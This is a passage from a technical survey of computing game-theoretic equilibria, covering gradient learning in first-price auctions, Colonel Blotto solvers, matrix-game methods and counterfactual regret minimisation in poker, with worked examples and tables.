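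In the kinked example, the error peaks at 0.15 for a bidder with valuation 1/2. The gradient shifts this peak towards higher valuations, so bidders there move away from equilibrium and the squared distance rises. Because the peak does not grow, the largest error over all valuations measures progress better than the squared distance.

A rigorous proof is harder because bid functions can develop kinks even when they start smooth, and the formula for the gradient divides by zero where they are flat. Bichler and colleagues use viscosity solutions, which extend differential equations to functions with kinks. They prove that if one bid function starts below another, it stays below. The learned bids therefore stay between two copies of the equilibrium, one shifted up and one shifted down, by an amount that shrinks over time.

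The theorem covers every continuous starting function that never decreases and keeps bids between zero and the bidder's valuation. For example, two bidders who start by bidding zero at every valuation soon bid the same fraction of every valuation. That fraction rises towards 1/2, and the largest error is below 0.01 by time 1.

Convergence is much slower with more bidders. For uniform valuations, the largest error at time t is at most e^(−t) with two bidders and (1 + (n − 2)t)^(−1/(n−2)) with n ≥ 3. These bounds guarantee an error of at most 0.1 by time 2.3 with two bidders, 9 with three and about 12 million with ten. The worst-case error has the same order as the bounds. Convergence slows because bidders with low valuations almost never win against many rivals, which makes their gradient tiny. For the same reason, their errors have little effect on their payoffs.

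The argument works for any game whose gradient has the same form. The direct cost of a higher bid must not depend on the bid, and the value of winning one more auction must fall linearly with the bid. This covers auctions of several identical units in which each bidder wants one and winners pay their bids, generalised first-price auctions for advertising slots, and price competition between firms with private costs and fixed demand. It excludes risk-averse bidders and all-pay auctions. With two bidders and uniform valuations, the gradient of an all-pay auction is v/b′(v) − 1, and the error changes at the rate −y′(v)/b′(v). The gradient still moves errors towards higher valuations, but the errors do not shrink as they move.

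In some games of this form, the bids converge to a strategy that is not an equilibrium, so users would still have to check best responses in those games. In first-price auctions, the limit is always the equilibrium.

The most important restriction in Bichler and colleagues' theorem is that all bidders share one bid function and update it in the same way. They leave open what happens when bidders learn separately, with different starting points, step sizes or noise. The theorem also does not apply directly to neural networks or SODA's probability tables, the methods that produced most of the evidence.

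They do prove convergence for their own grid algorithm, but their bound on the number of steps grows like ε^(−(2n−3)) for error ε and n ≥ 3 bidders. Halving the error multiplies this bound by 8 with three bidders and by 131,072 with ten.

### Semicoarse equilibria

Other proofs cover bidders who learn separately, but describe only their average play. By itself, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which in a first-price auction can be far from the Nash equilibrium. *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (Ahunbay, 2025) explains why projected gradient ascent satisfies further conditions.

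Ignoring projections, a gradient step moves a player's mixed strategy x by η∇u, where u is the player's payoff and η is the step size. The step therefore changes any smooth, bounded function h of x by about η∇h · ∇u. Because h is bounded, these changes cannot keep adding up, so the average of ∇h · ∇u cannot stay positive. But ∇h · ∇u is also the rate at which the player's payoff would rise if they shifted their strategy along ∇h, so in the long run the player has no regret about not making such shifts. For finite games, the proof also requires that moving along ∇h never makes a probability negative.

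Quadratic functions h lead to semicoarse correlated equilibria, which Ahunbay and Bichler introduced in 2025. In such an equilibrium, a player cannot gain on average by replacing every action in some set with a random action outside it. They also cannot gain by arranging some actions in a cycle and replacing each with one of its two neighbours, chosen by a coin toss. In a cycle of two actions, this swaps them.

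These conditions rule out the earlier example in which both players use only the dominated actions A⁻ and B⁻ yet have no regret. A player would gain 0.1 in half the rounds by playing A instead of A⁻.

### Eliminating low bids when values are known

*Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, June 2026) applies this idea to first-price auctions in which each buyer has a fixed integer value, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_N. Buyers bid whole numbers below their own value, and a random draw decides ties. The two buyers with the highest values run projected gradient ascent with step sizes that give low regret. The others may choose any bids below their values.

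In the long run, average welfare (the winner's value) is at least v₁ − 2 and average revenue is at least v₂ − 2. If v₁ exceeds v₂ by 2 or more, buyer 1 bids exactly v₂ in almost all rounds, so revenue approaches v₂, as in a second-price auction.

The proof eliminates buyer 1's bids one by one, starting with the lowest. To eliminate a bid, Ahunbay and colleagues construct a potential, a function h whose rate of change ∇h · ∇u, summed over the learning buyers, is always at least the probability that buyer 1 makes that bid. Since the average rate of change cannot stay positive, the average probability of the bid must go to zero.

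Quadratic potentials are not enough to prove convergence when only two buyers have the highest value. Suppose two buyers value the object at 10 and both bid 0. Each wins half the time and earns 5 on average. A proof using a quadratic potential relies on comparing this with a random bid between 1 and 9, which always wins but also earns 5 on average, so the comparison shows no gain. If three buyers tied at 0, each would earn 3.33 on average, and a random higher bid would earn more. This is why Ahunbay and Bichler could prove convergence with three or more highest-value buyers but not with two.

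Ahunbay and colleagues solved the problem with cubic potentials, which can give some of the higher bids more weight than others. In the example, they put extra weight on a bid of 1, which earns 9. The full potential adds up two parts:

- **Buyer 1's part** moves probability from the lowest remaining bid to higher ones. This raises buyer 1's payoff whenever a rival has bid more.
- **Buyer 2's part** moves probability from equally low or lower bids to higher ones. This raises buyer 2's payoff when buyer 1 makes the lowest bid and nobody else has bid more. It has enough weight to outweigh any loss to buyer 1.

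Once the proof has eliminated the lowest bid, the same argument applies to the next one. A later potential may fall when a buyer makes a bid that has already been eliminated, so the final step combines all the potentials, with weights chosen so that such falls don't affect the result. When two buyers each value the item at 10, the process eliminates buyer 1's bids from 0 to 7. It has to stop there, because both buyers bidding 8 is an equilibrium, and so is both bidding 9.

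The theorem does not cover the last iterate, and its bound on the time needed grows exponentially with v₂. Ahunbay and colleagues say a better choice of weights may make the bound polynomial, but they have not shown this.

### Average play when values are private

In October 2026, Bürgermeister and colleagues extended semicoarse equilibria to auctions with private valuations by applying the conditions to each valuation separately. They proved that if bidders run projected gradient ascent with exact gradients on a grid, every limit of their average play satisfies these conditions. The proof covers a method close to the one used for the tables in the SODA paper, and it doesn't require bidders to share a strategy.

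The remaining question is how far such play can be from equilibrium. Earlier work by Ahunbay and Bichler answered it for the case where the distribution function of valuations is strictly concave, so that low valuations are more common than high ones. In that case, even the coarse correlated equilibria converge to the Nash equilibrium as the grid gets finer, so any low-regret method works on average. In other cases, the coarse correlated equilibria can stay far from the Nash equilibrium.

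Bürgermeister and colleagues studied such a case, with two bidders whose valuations lie below z with probability z². They used linear programming to find the semicoarse equilibrium furthest from the true equilibrium. On a grid with ξ intervals, the mean squared distance between the two was roughly 1/(10ξ). With 20 intervals, the typical bid error is about 0.07, slightly more than the grid spacing of 0.05.

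This evidence is numerical and does not prove convergence. The linear programs grow so quickly that one with 30 intervals has about 180,000 variables, and the researchers did not try finer grids. The distance also shrinks slowly when valuations cluster tightly around one value or are mostly high.

### Why hardness results do not contradict these proofs

In 2014 Yang Cai and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an exact Bayes–Nash equilibrium is PP-hard for certain auctions that sell several objects at once. PP is a class of counting-type problems that complexity theorists consider far harder than PPAD. According to Ahunbay, the result holds for second-price auctions even if every bidder either adds up the values of the objects they win or wants only one of them.

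The difficulty of computing an equilibrium in a single-object first-price auction depends on the tie-breaking rule. In 2023 Xi Chen and Binghui Peng gave an algorithm that approximates an equilibrium to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time when ties are broken uniformly at random. They also proved that the approximation problem is PPAD-complete under other tie-breaking rules.

The convergence proofs concern auctions whose equilibria are easy to find. Symmetric first-price auctions have a formula for the equilibrium, and Ahunbay and colleagues point out that one can write down an equilibrium immediately when values are known. The proofs also don't rely on unusual tie-breaking rules. Bidders with continuous valuations and strictly increasing bid functions almost never tie, and the model with known values breaks ties at random.

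If PPAD problems are hard, the hardness results rule out a gradient method that quickly approximates an equilibrium in every first-price auction under every tie-breaking rule. A proof that gradient learning converges in a hard class of auctions would contradict these results only if it also guaranteed fast convergence.

### Auctions without a proof

For all-pay auctions, Bürgermeister and colleagues cite a proof by Ahunbay and Bichler that low-regret methods approach the equilibrium on average, but the proof does not cover the last iterate. For first-price auctions with private valuations, there is no proof that separate learners converge in the last iterate, even if the bidders are symmetric.

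None of these theorems shows that learning reaches equilibrium when bidders' private valuations follow different distributions, when bidders are risk-averse, or in split-award, combinatorial and sequential auctions or Tullock contests. A general method would be most useful in these games, because few of them have formulas for their equilibria. The broadest of the theorems is the one on average play by Bürgermeister and colleagues, which holds for any finite game with private information but guarantees only a semicoarse equilibrium. They measured how far such equilibria can be from the Nash equilibrium only in first-price auctions with symmetric bidders.

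## Mixed equilibria in Blotto contests and general-sum matrix games

In most of the auctions above, a bidder's equilibrium bid depends only on their valuation. Other games have no equilibrium without randomisation, because an opponent who can predict a player's choice can narrowly outdo it. A solver must then find a probability distribution, which may cover infinitely many actions.

In the visibility game, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The player with the higher number x earns 1 − x, and the other earns the gap between the two numbers. The higher player can always gain by moving down to just above the other, so no two different numbers form an equilibrium. In 2008 Lotker and colleagues proved that the game has only one equilibrium, in mixed strategies. To find it, suppose the opponent's number has density p(x). Raising x by a tiny amount d costs d, whoever is higher. It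 also overtakes the opponent with probability p(x)d, which gains 1 − x. The slope of the expected payoff is therefore

(1 − x)p(x) − 1

A player randomises only over equally good numbers, so this slope must be zero, which gives p(x) = 1/(1 − x). The probabilities add up to 1 at x = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, so neither player chooses a higher number.

Colonel Blotto, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921, is the standard model of competition with limited resources. Two players each divide a budget among several battlefields, and whoever allocates more to a battlefield wins it. With three equal battlefields and budgets of 1, an opponent who knows a player's allocation can give up the best-defended battlefield and narrowly win the other two. In equilibrium, a player's allocation to each battlefield is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3. An opponent who puts s on a battlefield then wins it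 with probability at most 3s/2, so an opponent with a budget of 1 wins at most 1.5 battlefields on average. Drawing three such allocations that always add up to 1 is harder than drawing each one separately.

### Networks that turn noise into actions

Martin and Sandholm trained neural networks to play such distributions. Their networks take random numbers as an extra input, so the same observation can lead to different actions. In the visibility game, the network only has to learn the function 1 − e^(−z), which turns noise z drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 into exactly the equilibrium distribution.

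Ordinary differentiation would fail here for the same reason as in first-price auctions. If the opponent's number is fixed, a player's payoff has slope −1 except at the jump, so a player following the average slope would lower its number to 0. Martin and Sandholm therefore perturbed the network's parameters instead, as in neural pseudogradient ascent, and used networks of the same size. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

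In Blotto with three battlefields, networks without noise did badly, and one random number helped only slightly. With two or more, they performed well, and their strategies approached the known solution over 180 million training steps. An allocation has two free dimensions, since the third battlefield gets whatever remains. A smooth function of one random number traces only a curve through this two-dimensional space. To approximate the whole area, the curve would have to fold back and forth many times, which requires a large, complicated network.

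The number of random inputs a strategy network needs depends on the dimension of the equilibrium distribution, which can be smaller than that of the action space. Martin and Sandholm tested this on an auction of three chopsticks, in which a pair is worth 1 and a single chopstick is worth nothing. A bid consists of three numbers, but the equilibrium bids lie on the surface of a tetrahedron, which is two-dimensional. Networks given two random numbers did about as well as those given more. In the visibility game, however, networks given more than one random number converged faster, even though one is enough to represent the equilibrium.

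To measure how much a Blotto player could gain by deviating, Martin and Sandholm tried all 231 ways to split 20 units among three battlefields. This can underestimate the gain, since a better allocation may lie between the ones they tried. Their approach has the advantage that one network can handle many related games. They also trained networks on Blotto with random budgets, which both players saw before choosing their allocations.

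### Particles and double oracle

Particle methods represent a mixed strategy as a finite set of weighted points. At each step, the player adjusts the weights with a multiplicative update and moves each point along the gradient of its payoff. Because the points can move, the method doesn't need a fine grid. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues developed this approach for zero-sum games in 2020.

Gradient-based learning works best when payoffs are smooth. In the visibility game, every point would slide towards 0, because the payoff's slope against a finite set of opposing points is −1 except at the jumps. In Blotto, the slope is zero except at the jumps, so the points would not move. Both games would need smoothing or perturbation-based slopes, like those used in auctions.

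The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, solves games without using gradients. It starts with a few actions for each player and solves the game restricted to them. It then adds each player's best response from the full game, and repeats until no best response improves on the current strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, the algorithm first adds paper. Both players then play paper in the restricted game, so the algorithm adds scissors, which makes all three actions available.

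This saves work when an equilibrium needs only a small fraction of the actions. As Martin and Sandholm recount, researchers extended the algorithm to continuous games in 2021. They found best responses by grid search in one-dimensional games and by mixed-integer linear programming in Blotto. The method converges quickly in low-dimensional strategy spaces, but best responses become difficult to find as the dimension grows. The result also applies to only one set of budgets, whereas a network can adapt to others.

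The simplest alternative is a fixed grid. Abraham (2023), in *A Game of Competition for Risk*, used one for a game in which two firms choose their own probability of failure. The riskier of the surviving firms wins a prize of 1, and a firm that fails pays a penalty. With a penalty of 1, the equilibrium has a formula, and the firms mix over failure probabilities between 0 and about 0.382. Abraham ran regret-minimising algorithms on a grid to study versions with market frictions and correlated failures, where it may not be possible to derive a formula.

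### Linear programs for Blotto

Most specialised Blotto solvers treat the discrete version, in which players place whole troops. A player with n troops and K battlefields has C(n + K − 1, K − 1) possible allocations. For 30 troops and 20 battlefields this is about 19 trillion, so the payoff matrix is too large to write down.

*From Duels to Battlefields* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) showed how to compute an equilibrium anyway. Expected payoffs depend only on the probability of placing j troops on battlefield i, which takes 620 numbers in this example. The paper's linear program needs exponentially many constraints to ensure that these probabilities come from allocations that use exactly n troops. It is solved with the ellipsoid method, which takes polynomial time but is too slow in practice. The algorithm's running time is on the order of n¹²K⁴ according to *Faster and Simpler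 Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* (Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016), and n¹³K¹⁴ according to *Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022).

Behnezhad and colleagues replaced this program with a much smaller one. They described an allocation as a path through a graph with one layer for each battlefield. An edge from a to b in layer i means that the player has placed a troops on the earlier battlefields and places b − a on battlefield i. A mixed strategy is then a flow of one unit from 0 troops to n troops. The flow on an edge is the probability of using it, and the only constraints are that no flow is negative and that inflow equals outflow at every intermediate node.

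The opponent's best response is also a path, namely the one with the highest total payoff. Let W(i, j) be the opponent's expected payoff from placing j troops on battlefield i, and let D(i, b) be an upper bound on what b troops can earn on the first i battlefields. The program requires

D(i, b) ≥ D(i − 1, a) + W(i, b − a)

for every a ≤ b, and makes the final bound as small as possible. The program has on the order of n²K variables and constraints. In the journal version, *Fast and Simple Solutions of Blotto Games* (2022), they also prove that no linear program for the set of equilibrium strategies can do with fewer constraints by more than a constant factor.

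The same representation works when each battlefield is itself a game. In *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025), players first place their troops and then play a zero-sum matrix game on each battlefield, with payoffs that depend on the troops there. If the overall payoff is the sum over battlefields, a linear program or a regret-minimising method on the flows finds an equilibrium. If the overall payoff is that of the worst battlefield and both players place troops, an equilibrium may not exist.

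### Sampling multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights appears unsuitable for Blotto because it needs a weight for each of the trillions of allocations. Beaglehole and colleagues found a way to draw allocations with the right probabilities without listing them. An allocation's accumulated loss is the sum of its losses on the individual battlefields, so its weight is a product with one factor for each battlefield. If L(i, j) is the accumulated loss from placing j troops on battlefield i, and β is a constant slightly below 1, the total weight of all ways to place m troops on the first i battlefields is

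f(i, m) = Σⱼ β^L(i, j) · f(i − 1, m − j)

In each round, each player uses these totals to draw an allocation one battlefield at a time, starting from the last, and plays it. The average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium because the game is zero-sum.

For bounded payoffs and at most on the order of K² troops, computing an ε-approximate equilibrium takes about nK²/ε² time, ignoring logarithmic factors. For larger armies, another version of the algorithm takes about K⁴ log⁴(n)/ε⁶. Its running time barely depends on the number of troops, but halving ε multiplies it by 64.

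Valles and Beaglehole (2024) implemented the method in *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting by a generalized Colonel Blotto*. The table compares their running times with those that Behnezhad and colleagues published for the linear program.

| Battlefields | Troops of the two players | Linear program, exact | Sampled multiplicative weights, total regret below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
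| 10 | 20 and 20 | 3.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 10 | 30 and 30 | 31 s | 4.8 s |
| 15 | 30 and 30 | 141 s | 9.7 s |
| 20 | 20 and 20 | 46 s | 9.4 s |
| 20 | 25 and 30 | 52 s | 14 s |
| 20 | 30 and 30 | 553 s | 18 s |

Sampling clearly scales better, but the times are not directly comparable because the linear program finds an exact equilibrium, while the sampled method stops at an approximate one. Valles and Beaglehole also seem to have quoted the linear program's time rather than measuring it themselves, although both teams used dual-core machines. For the largest game, the table gives 18 seconds, but the text of their appendix gives just over 11. The linear program's time also depends on more than the size of the game. With 20 battlefields, it took ten times as long for 30 troops against 30 as for 25 against 30, although the number of constraints was almost the same.

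Sampling is most useful in games too large for the linear program. Valles and Beaglehole solved a game with 10 battlefields and 2,500 troops per player to within 5% in 6 hours and 16 minutes, whereas the linear program would need about 31 million flow variables for each player. High accuracy is harder because the weights eventually become too small for the computer to store. With β closer to 1 and 100,000 rounds, total regret was about 0.01 to 0.04, though the strategies were much closer to equilibrium than the regret bound implied.

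With sampled allocations, optimistic multiplicative weights took 18.4 seconds instead of 17.6 in the largest game. The opponent's allocation changes randomly from round to round, so the latest payoff is probably a poor forecast of the next.

These results combine general and specialised methods. Multiplicative weights is a general first-order method, but the sampler that makes it practical uses the same budget structure as the linear program.

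### Why a finer grid can fail

One might expect to solve continuous Blotto by solving the discrete game with ever smaller units. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, show that this can fail. In their example there are two battlefields worth 1/2 each, and the players have budgets of 1 and 2/3. On a grid with steps of 1/30, the budgets are 30 and 20 units. The stronger player uses these allocations:

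| Units on the first battlefield | Units on the second battlefield | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 19 | 1/6 |
| 20 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 21 | 9 | 1/6 |

The weaker player puts 0, 10 or 20 units on the first battlefield with equal probability and the rest on the second. This is an exact equilibrium on the grid, where the weaker player earns 1/3. But an off-grid split of 9.5 and 10.5 units earns 5/12, because 9.5 narrowly beats 9 and 10.5 narrowly beats 10. On the grid, beating 9 takes 10 units, and the remaining 10 only tie on the second battlefield. The same construction works on arbitrarily fine grids, and the gain from deviating is always 1/12.

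In the auctions covered by the discretisation theorem, refining the grid reduces the error, because a bidder who rounds up a bid pays at most one small step more. In Blotto the budget is fixed, so an extra step on one battlefield must come from another, where losing it may turn a win into a tie. Some equilibria of the grid game may still be accurate, but a solver is not guaranteed to find one.

Bichler and Ghosh therefore use a different finite set of allocations, chosen to include every useful combination of ties and narrow wins. They combine multiplicative weights with dynamic programming to find an ε-approximate equilibrium of the continuous game. With n battlefields and n* the smaller of n and 1/ε, their method takes on the order of n + n*²/ε⁵ arithmetic operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 battlefields and ε = 0.05, the second term is about 1.3 billion.

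Finding an exact solution takes much less computation when no battlefield is too valuable. Here the stronger player's budget and the total value of the battlefields are each scaled to 1, and b is the weaker player's budget. If no battlefield is worth more than b/2, Bichler and Ghosh's method computes an exact equilibrium and draws each allocation in time proportional to the number of battlefields. This covers the three-battlefield game with equal budgets, on which Martin and Sandholm's networks trained for 180 million steps.

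These fast algorithms require the two players to agree on the value of each battlefield, or to satisfy a similar condition. In *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026) prove that approximating an equilibrium of discrete Blotto is PPAD-hard if one player's gain on a battlefield need not equal the other's loss. This is true even with two battlefields and four payoff levels on each. The problem is tractable if the sum of the players' payoffs depends on the interaction between their allocations in only a few independent ways.

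With five players who value battlefields differently, the problem is also PPAD-hard if tied players split a battlefield's value. If each tied player gets the full value instead, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a pure equilibrium for any number of players.

### Pivoting, enumeration and path-following

Solvers for general two-player matrix games rely on the fact that every action a player uses in equilibrium must be a best response. Support enumeration starts with a guess at each player's support, the set of actions that player uses. It then solves linear equations that make those actions equally good and checks that no other action is better. In games without payoff coincidences, both supports have the same size, which leaves about 185,000 possible pairs of supports when each player has 10 actions and about 138 billion when each has 20.

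The Lemke–Howson algorithm, from 1964, avoids trying them all. It follows a path on which every action is either unused or a best response, with one exception. The path ends when the exception disappears. Consider a game in which both players have these payoffs:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 4 | 1 |
| Player plays B | 0 | 0 |

A is always better than B, so the only equilibrium is for both players to play A. Suppose player 1 starts by playing B. Player 2's best response is A, and player 1's best response to that is also A. Player 1 therefore adds A to its strategy, the weight on B falls to zero, and both players are at the equilibrium.

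The path never repeats itself and always reaches an equilibrium, but in the worst case its length grows exponentially with the number of actions. The algorithm also does not extend directly to three or more players, because each player's expected payoff then depends on products of the opponents' probabilities, so the equations are no longer linear.

Path-following methods handle more players by starting from an easier game. One version starts from the quantal response equilibrium at a very high temperature τ, where everyone plays almost uniformly, then gradually lowers τ and follows the equilibrium. In the example, the probability of A is 0.567 at τ = 10, 0.746 at τ = 3 and 0.981 at τ = 1, and it approaches 1 as τ falls further.

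### Descending a measure of the deviation gains

Another approach turns the search for an equilibrium into a single minimisation problem. The Nikaido–Isoda function is exploitability times the number of players, or the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. If the two players in the example choose A with probabilities p and q, the function is

V(p, q) = (1 − p)(1 + 3q) + (1 − q)(1 + 3p)

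The first term is player 1's possible gain and the second is player 2's. At the equilibrium, p = q = 1 and V = 0. When both always play B, V = 2, because each could gain 1 by switching. But V rises if they start to move towards A:

| p = q | 0 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2 | 2.34 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 1.36 | 0 |

The slope of V with respect to p is 2 − 6q. If both probabilities start below 1/3, gradient descent on V therefore pushes them down to 0 and stops there, with both players using their worse action. This happens because, below 1/3, a player who moves towards A reduces their own missed gain but increases the opponent's by more. Simultaneous gradient ascent takes both players to A in this game, because the slopes of their payoffs with respect to their own probabilities, 1 + 3q and 1 + 3p, are always positive.

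Large games are also a problem, because a game with n players and m actions per player has n·mⁿ payoffs. With ten players and ten actions each, that is 100 billion payoffs, so a solver has to sample. But sampling makes the payoff estimates noisy, so estimates of the maximum in the Nikaido–Isoda function are too high on average.

In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023) constructed a loss that one can estimate from samples without bias. For each player, they subtract the mean of the payoff gradient's entries from each entry, which gives a zero vector if all the player's actions are equally good. The loss is a weighted sum of the squared lengths of these vectors, with one weight per player. It equals the Nikaido–Isoda function with each best response replaced by a small gradient step.

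Squaring a noisy estimate would introduce a new bias. If a payoff difference is equally likely to be 1 or −1, its average is zero but its average square is 1. Gemp and colleagues avoid this by multiplying two independent estimates, whose product in this example is zero on average. With ten players and ten actions, one estimate of the loss can require as few as 20 payoff samples.

This loss works only for equilibria in which players use all their actions. In the example with equal weights it is

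[(1 + 3q)² + (1 + 3p)²]/2

which is 16 at the equilibrium and only 1 when both players choose B. Gemp and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus, so that every action has positive probability in equilibrium. The loss is then zero at a quantal response equilibrium.

Descent can still stop at a local minimum that is not an equilibrium. At τ = 0.3, the loss in the example has such a minimum at p = q = 0.113, where each player could gain about 1.19 by switching to A. At τ = 1, descent can stop only at the quantal response equilibrium. Starting at a high temperature and lowering it slowly would therefore avoid the local minimum, much as path-following does.

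Gemp and colleagues use a four-player Blotto game to illustrate how poorly existing solvers scale. Of the seven applicable methods in Gambit, a standard software library for game theory, only the brute-force search for pure equilibria found any equilibrium within the one-hour time limit. In their comparison on large games, stochastic gradient descent on the new loss beat the best earlier methods in some games, but saddle points slowed it down in others.

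## Zero-sum sequential games solved in full: regret-based solvers and first-order methods

The fast Blotto solvers avoid listing trillions of allocations by describing a strategy as a flow through a graph. A similar description works for two-player zero-sum games, such as poker, where players move several times and hide information from each other. If the game fits in memory, a solver can then adjust the probability of every action in every situation.

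### Information sets and the sequence form

Kuhn poker, from 1950, is the standard small example. Two players each put 1 in the pot and receive one card from a deck of three: jack, queen and king. Player 1 checks or bets 1. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 checks, which ends the betting, or bets 1. If player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins.

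An information set is a group of game states that the player to move cannot tell apart. When player 1 holds the jack, player 1 does not know whether player 2 holds the queen or the king. These two states therefore belong to one information set, and player 1 must use the same strategy in both. Each player has six information sets in this game.

One could turn Kuhn poker into a matrix game by listing every plan that assigns one action to each information set. Each player has 2⁶ = 64 such plans, and the number grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Using action probabilities as the variables avoids this growth, but makes payoffs nonlinear in a player's own strategy. For instance, the chance that player 1 checks and later calls depends on the product of two of that player's probabilities.

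The sequence form has one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, equal to the product of the probabilities along it. Player 1's variables for the jack satisfy

x(check) + x(bet) = 1
x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check)

The probability of any ending is the chance of the deal times one entry of x times one entry of y. The expected payoff is therefore xᵀAy, where A lists the payoffs weighted by the chance of the deal. If player 1 bets the jack and player 2 calls with the queen, the entry is 1/6 × (−2) = −1/3. An equilibrium solves

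max over x in X of min over y in Y of xᵀAy

where X and Y are polytopes, regions with flat faces that linear constraints like those above define. In Kuhn poker x and y have 13 entries each, including one for the empty sequence. The construction requires that players never forget what they knew or did.

Player 1's gradient is Ay. Suppose player 2 chooses each action with probability 1/2. The gradient's entries for the jack, multiplied by 3 to cancel the 1/3 chance of being dealt that card, are as follows.

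| Sequence | Gradient entry |
|---|---|
| Bet | −1/2 |
| Check (player 2 checks too) | −1/2 |
| Check, then fold to a bet | −1/2 |
| Check, then call a bet | −1 |

We find a best response by working backward from the last decision. Folding there is better than calling, so checking is worth −1/2 − 1/2 = −1, and betting is better at −1/2. One such pass through the tree for each player gives the exploitability of a profile. When both players choose uniformly, a best response earns 1/2 for player 1 and 5/12 for player 2. The exploitability is half the sum, 11/24 or about 0.458. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) reports the same value.

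### Linear programming

Write player 1's constraints as Ex = e and player 2's as Fy = f, with no negative entries in x or y. Linear programming duality replaces the inner minimum by a maximum over new variables p, which leaves a single linear program:

maximise fᵀp subject to Fᵀp ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e, x ≥ 0

The vector p has one entry for each of player 2's information sets, plus one for the game as a whole. The program grows in proportion to the game tree, and standard solvers find an exact equilibrium.

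Memory limits this approach. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) notes that linear programming solves small games precisely but does not scale to extremely large ones. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has almost 10¹⁸ states, so researchers first reduced it to around 10⁷ states by treating similar cards alike.

Better formulations have since made linear programming practical for larger games. When two players with n possible hands each compare cards, the payoff matrix has n² entries, but running totals over the ranked hands contain the same information. In 2020 Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm used a factorisation of this kind to make the linear program much smaller, and found that commercial solvers were competitive with the best regret-based methods on poker endgames. Some general linear programming solvers are themselves first-order methods. PDLP, which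 David Applegate and colleagues published in 2021, follows gradients of both the program and its dual, with occasional restarts.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation, step by step

In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, divided the problem differently. Their algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), places a small independent learner at every information set. Each iteration does the following:

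1. For each action a at information set I, compute the counterfactual value v(I, a). This is the player's expected payoff from reaching I and choosing a, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent allow I to occur. The player's own probability of getting there does not count.
2. Add to the action's regret R(I, a) the difference between v(I, a) and the average value under the current strategy.
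3. Choose the next strategy by regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

σ(I, a) = max(R(I, a), 0) / Σ_b max(R(I, b), 0)

If no regret is positive, the player chooses uniformly.

The table shows this for player 1's first decision with the jack, when both players start uniformly and update at the same time.

| | Bet | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in iteration 1 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
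| Regret after iteration 1 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| Strategy in iteration 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff in iteration 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Regret after iteration 2 | 5/40 = 1/8 | 5/24 |
| Strategy in iteration 3 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

In iteration 1, betting with the jack does 0.375 better than the average payoff of −0.875. Multiplying this by the 1/3 chance of being dealt the jack gives a regret of 1/8 for betting. Player 1 then always bets the jack. But player 2 has also updated and now calls with the queen and the king, so betting loses 2. Checking and then folding would lose only 1, which adds 1/3 to the regret for checking. In equilibrium, player 1 bets the jack at most a third of the time.

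The first update lowers the exploitability of the players' current strategies from 0.458 to 0.333. The convergence guarantee applies to the average strategy, which weights each iteration by the player's own probability of reaching the information set. The average over the first two iterations has an exploitability of 0.313.

Local learning works because a player's gain from changing strategy throughout the tree is a weighted sum of local gains. The weights are the new strategy's own probabilities of reaching each information set, so they are at most 1, and a player's total regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive local regrets. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the regret per iteration is at most

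Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T

where Δ is the range of payoffs, |I| the number of the player's information sets, |A| the largest number of actions at any of them, and T the number of iterations. For Kuhn poker this is 33.9/√T, so guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 would take more than 11 million iterations. The actual number is far smaller.

Zinkevich and colleagues tested the method on simplified versions of limit hold'em that group cards into 5 to 10 buckets per betting round. To save time, each iteration drew one combination of buckets at random, so it had to visit only 18,496 states in the largest game.

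| Buckets | Game states | Iterations | Hours | Exploitability (thousandths of a small bet per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 billion | 100 million | 33 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 27.7 billion | 200 million | 75 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 276 billion | 750 million | 261 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1,646 billion | 2 billion | 326, on four processors | 2.2 |

A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale. The largest game had about a hundred times as many states as any that earlier methods had solved. However, the exploitability figures apply only within the simplified game, and an opponent who distinguishes cards more finely than that game allows could win more.

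### Clipping, discounting and predicting regrets

Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ sped up CFR with small changes. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), there are three: CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after every iteration, updates the players in turn, and gives iteration t a weight of t in the average. *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014) reports convergence more than ten times as fast as CFR. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em without grouping the cards.

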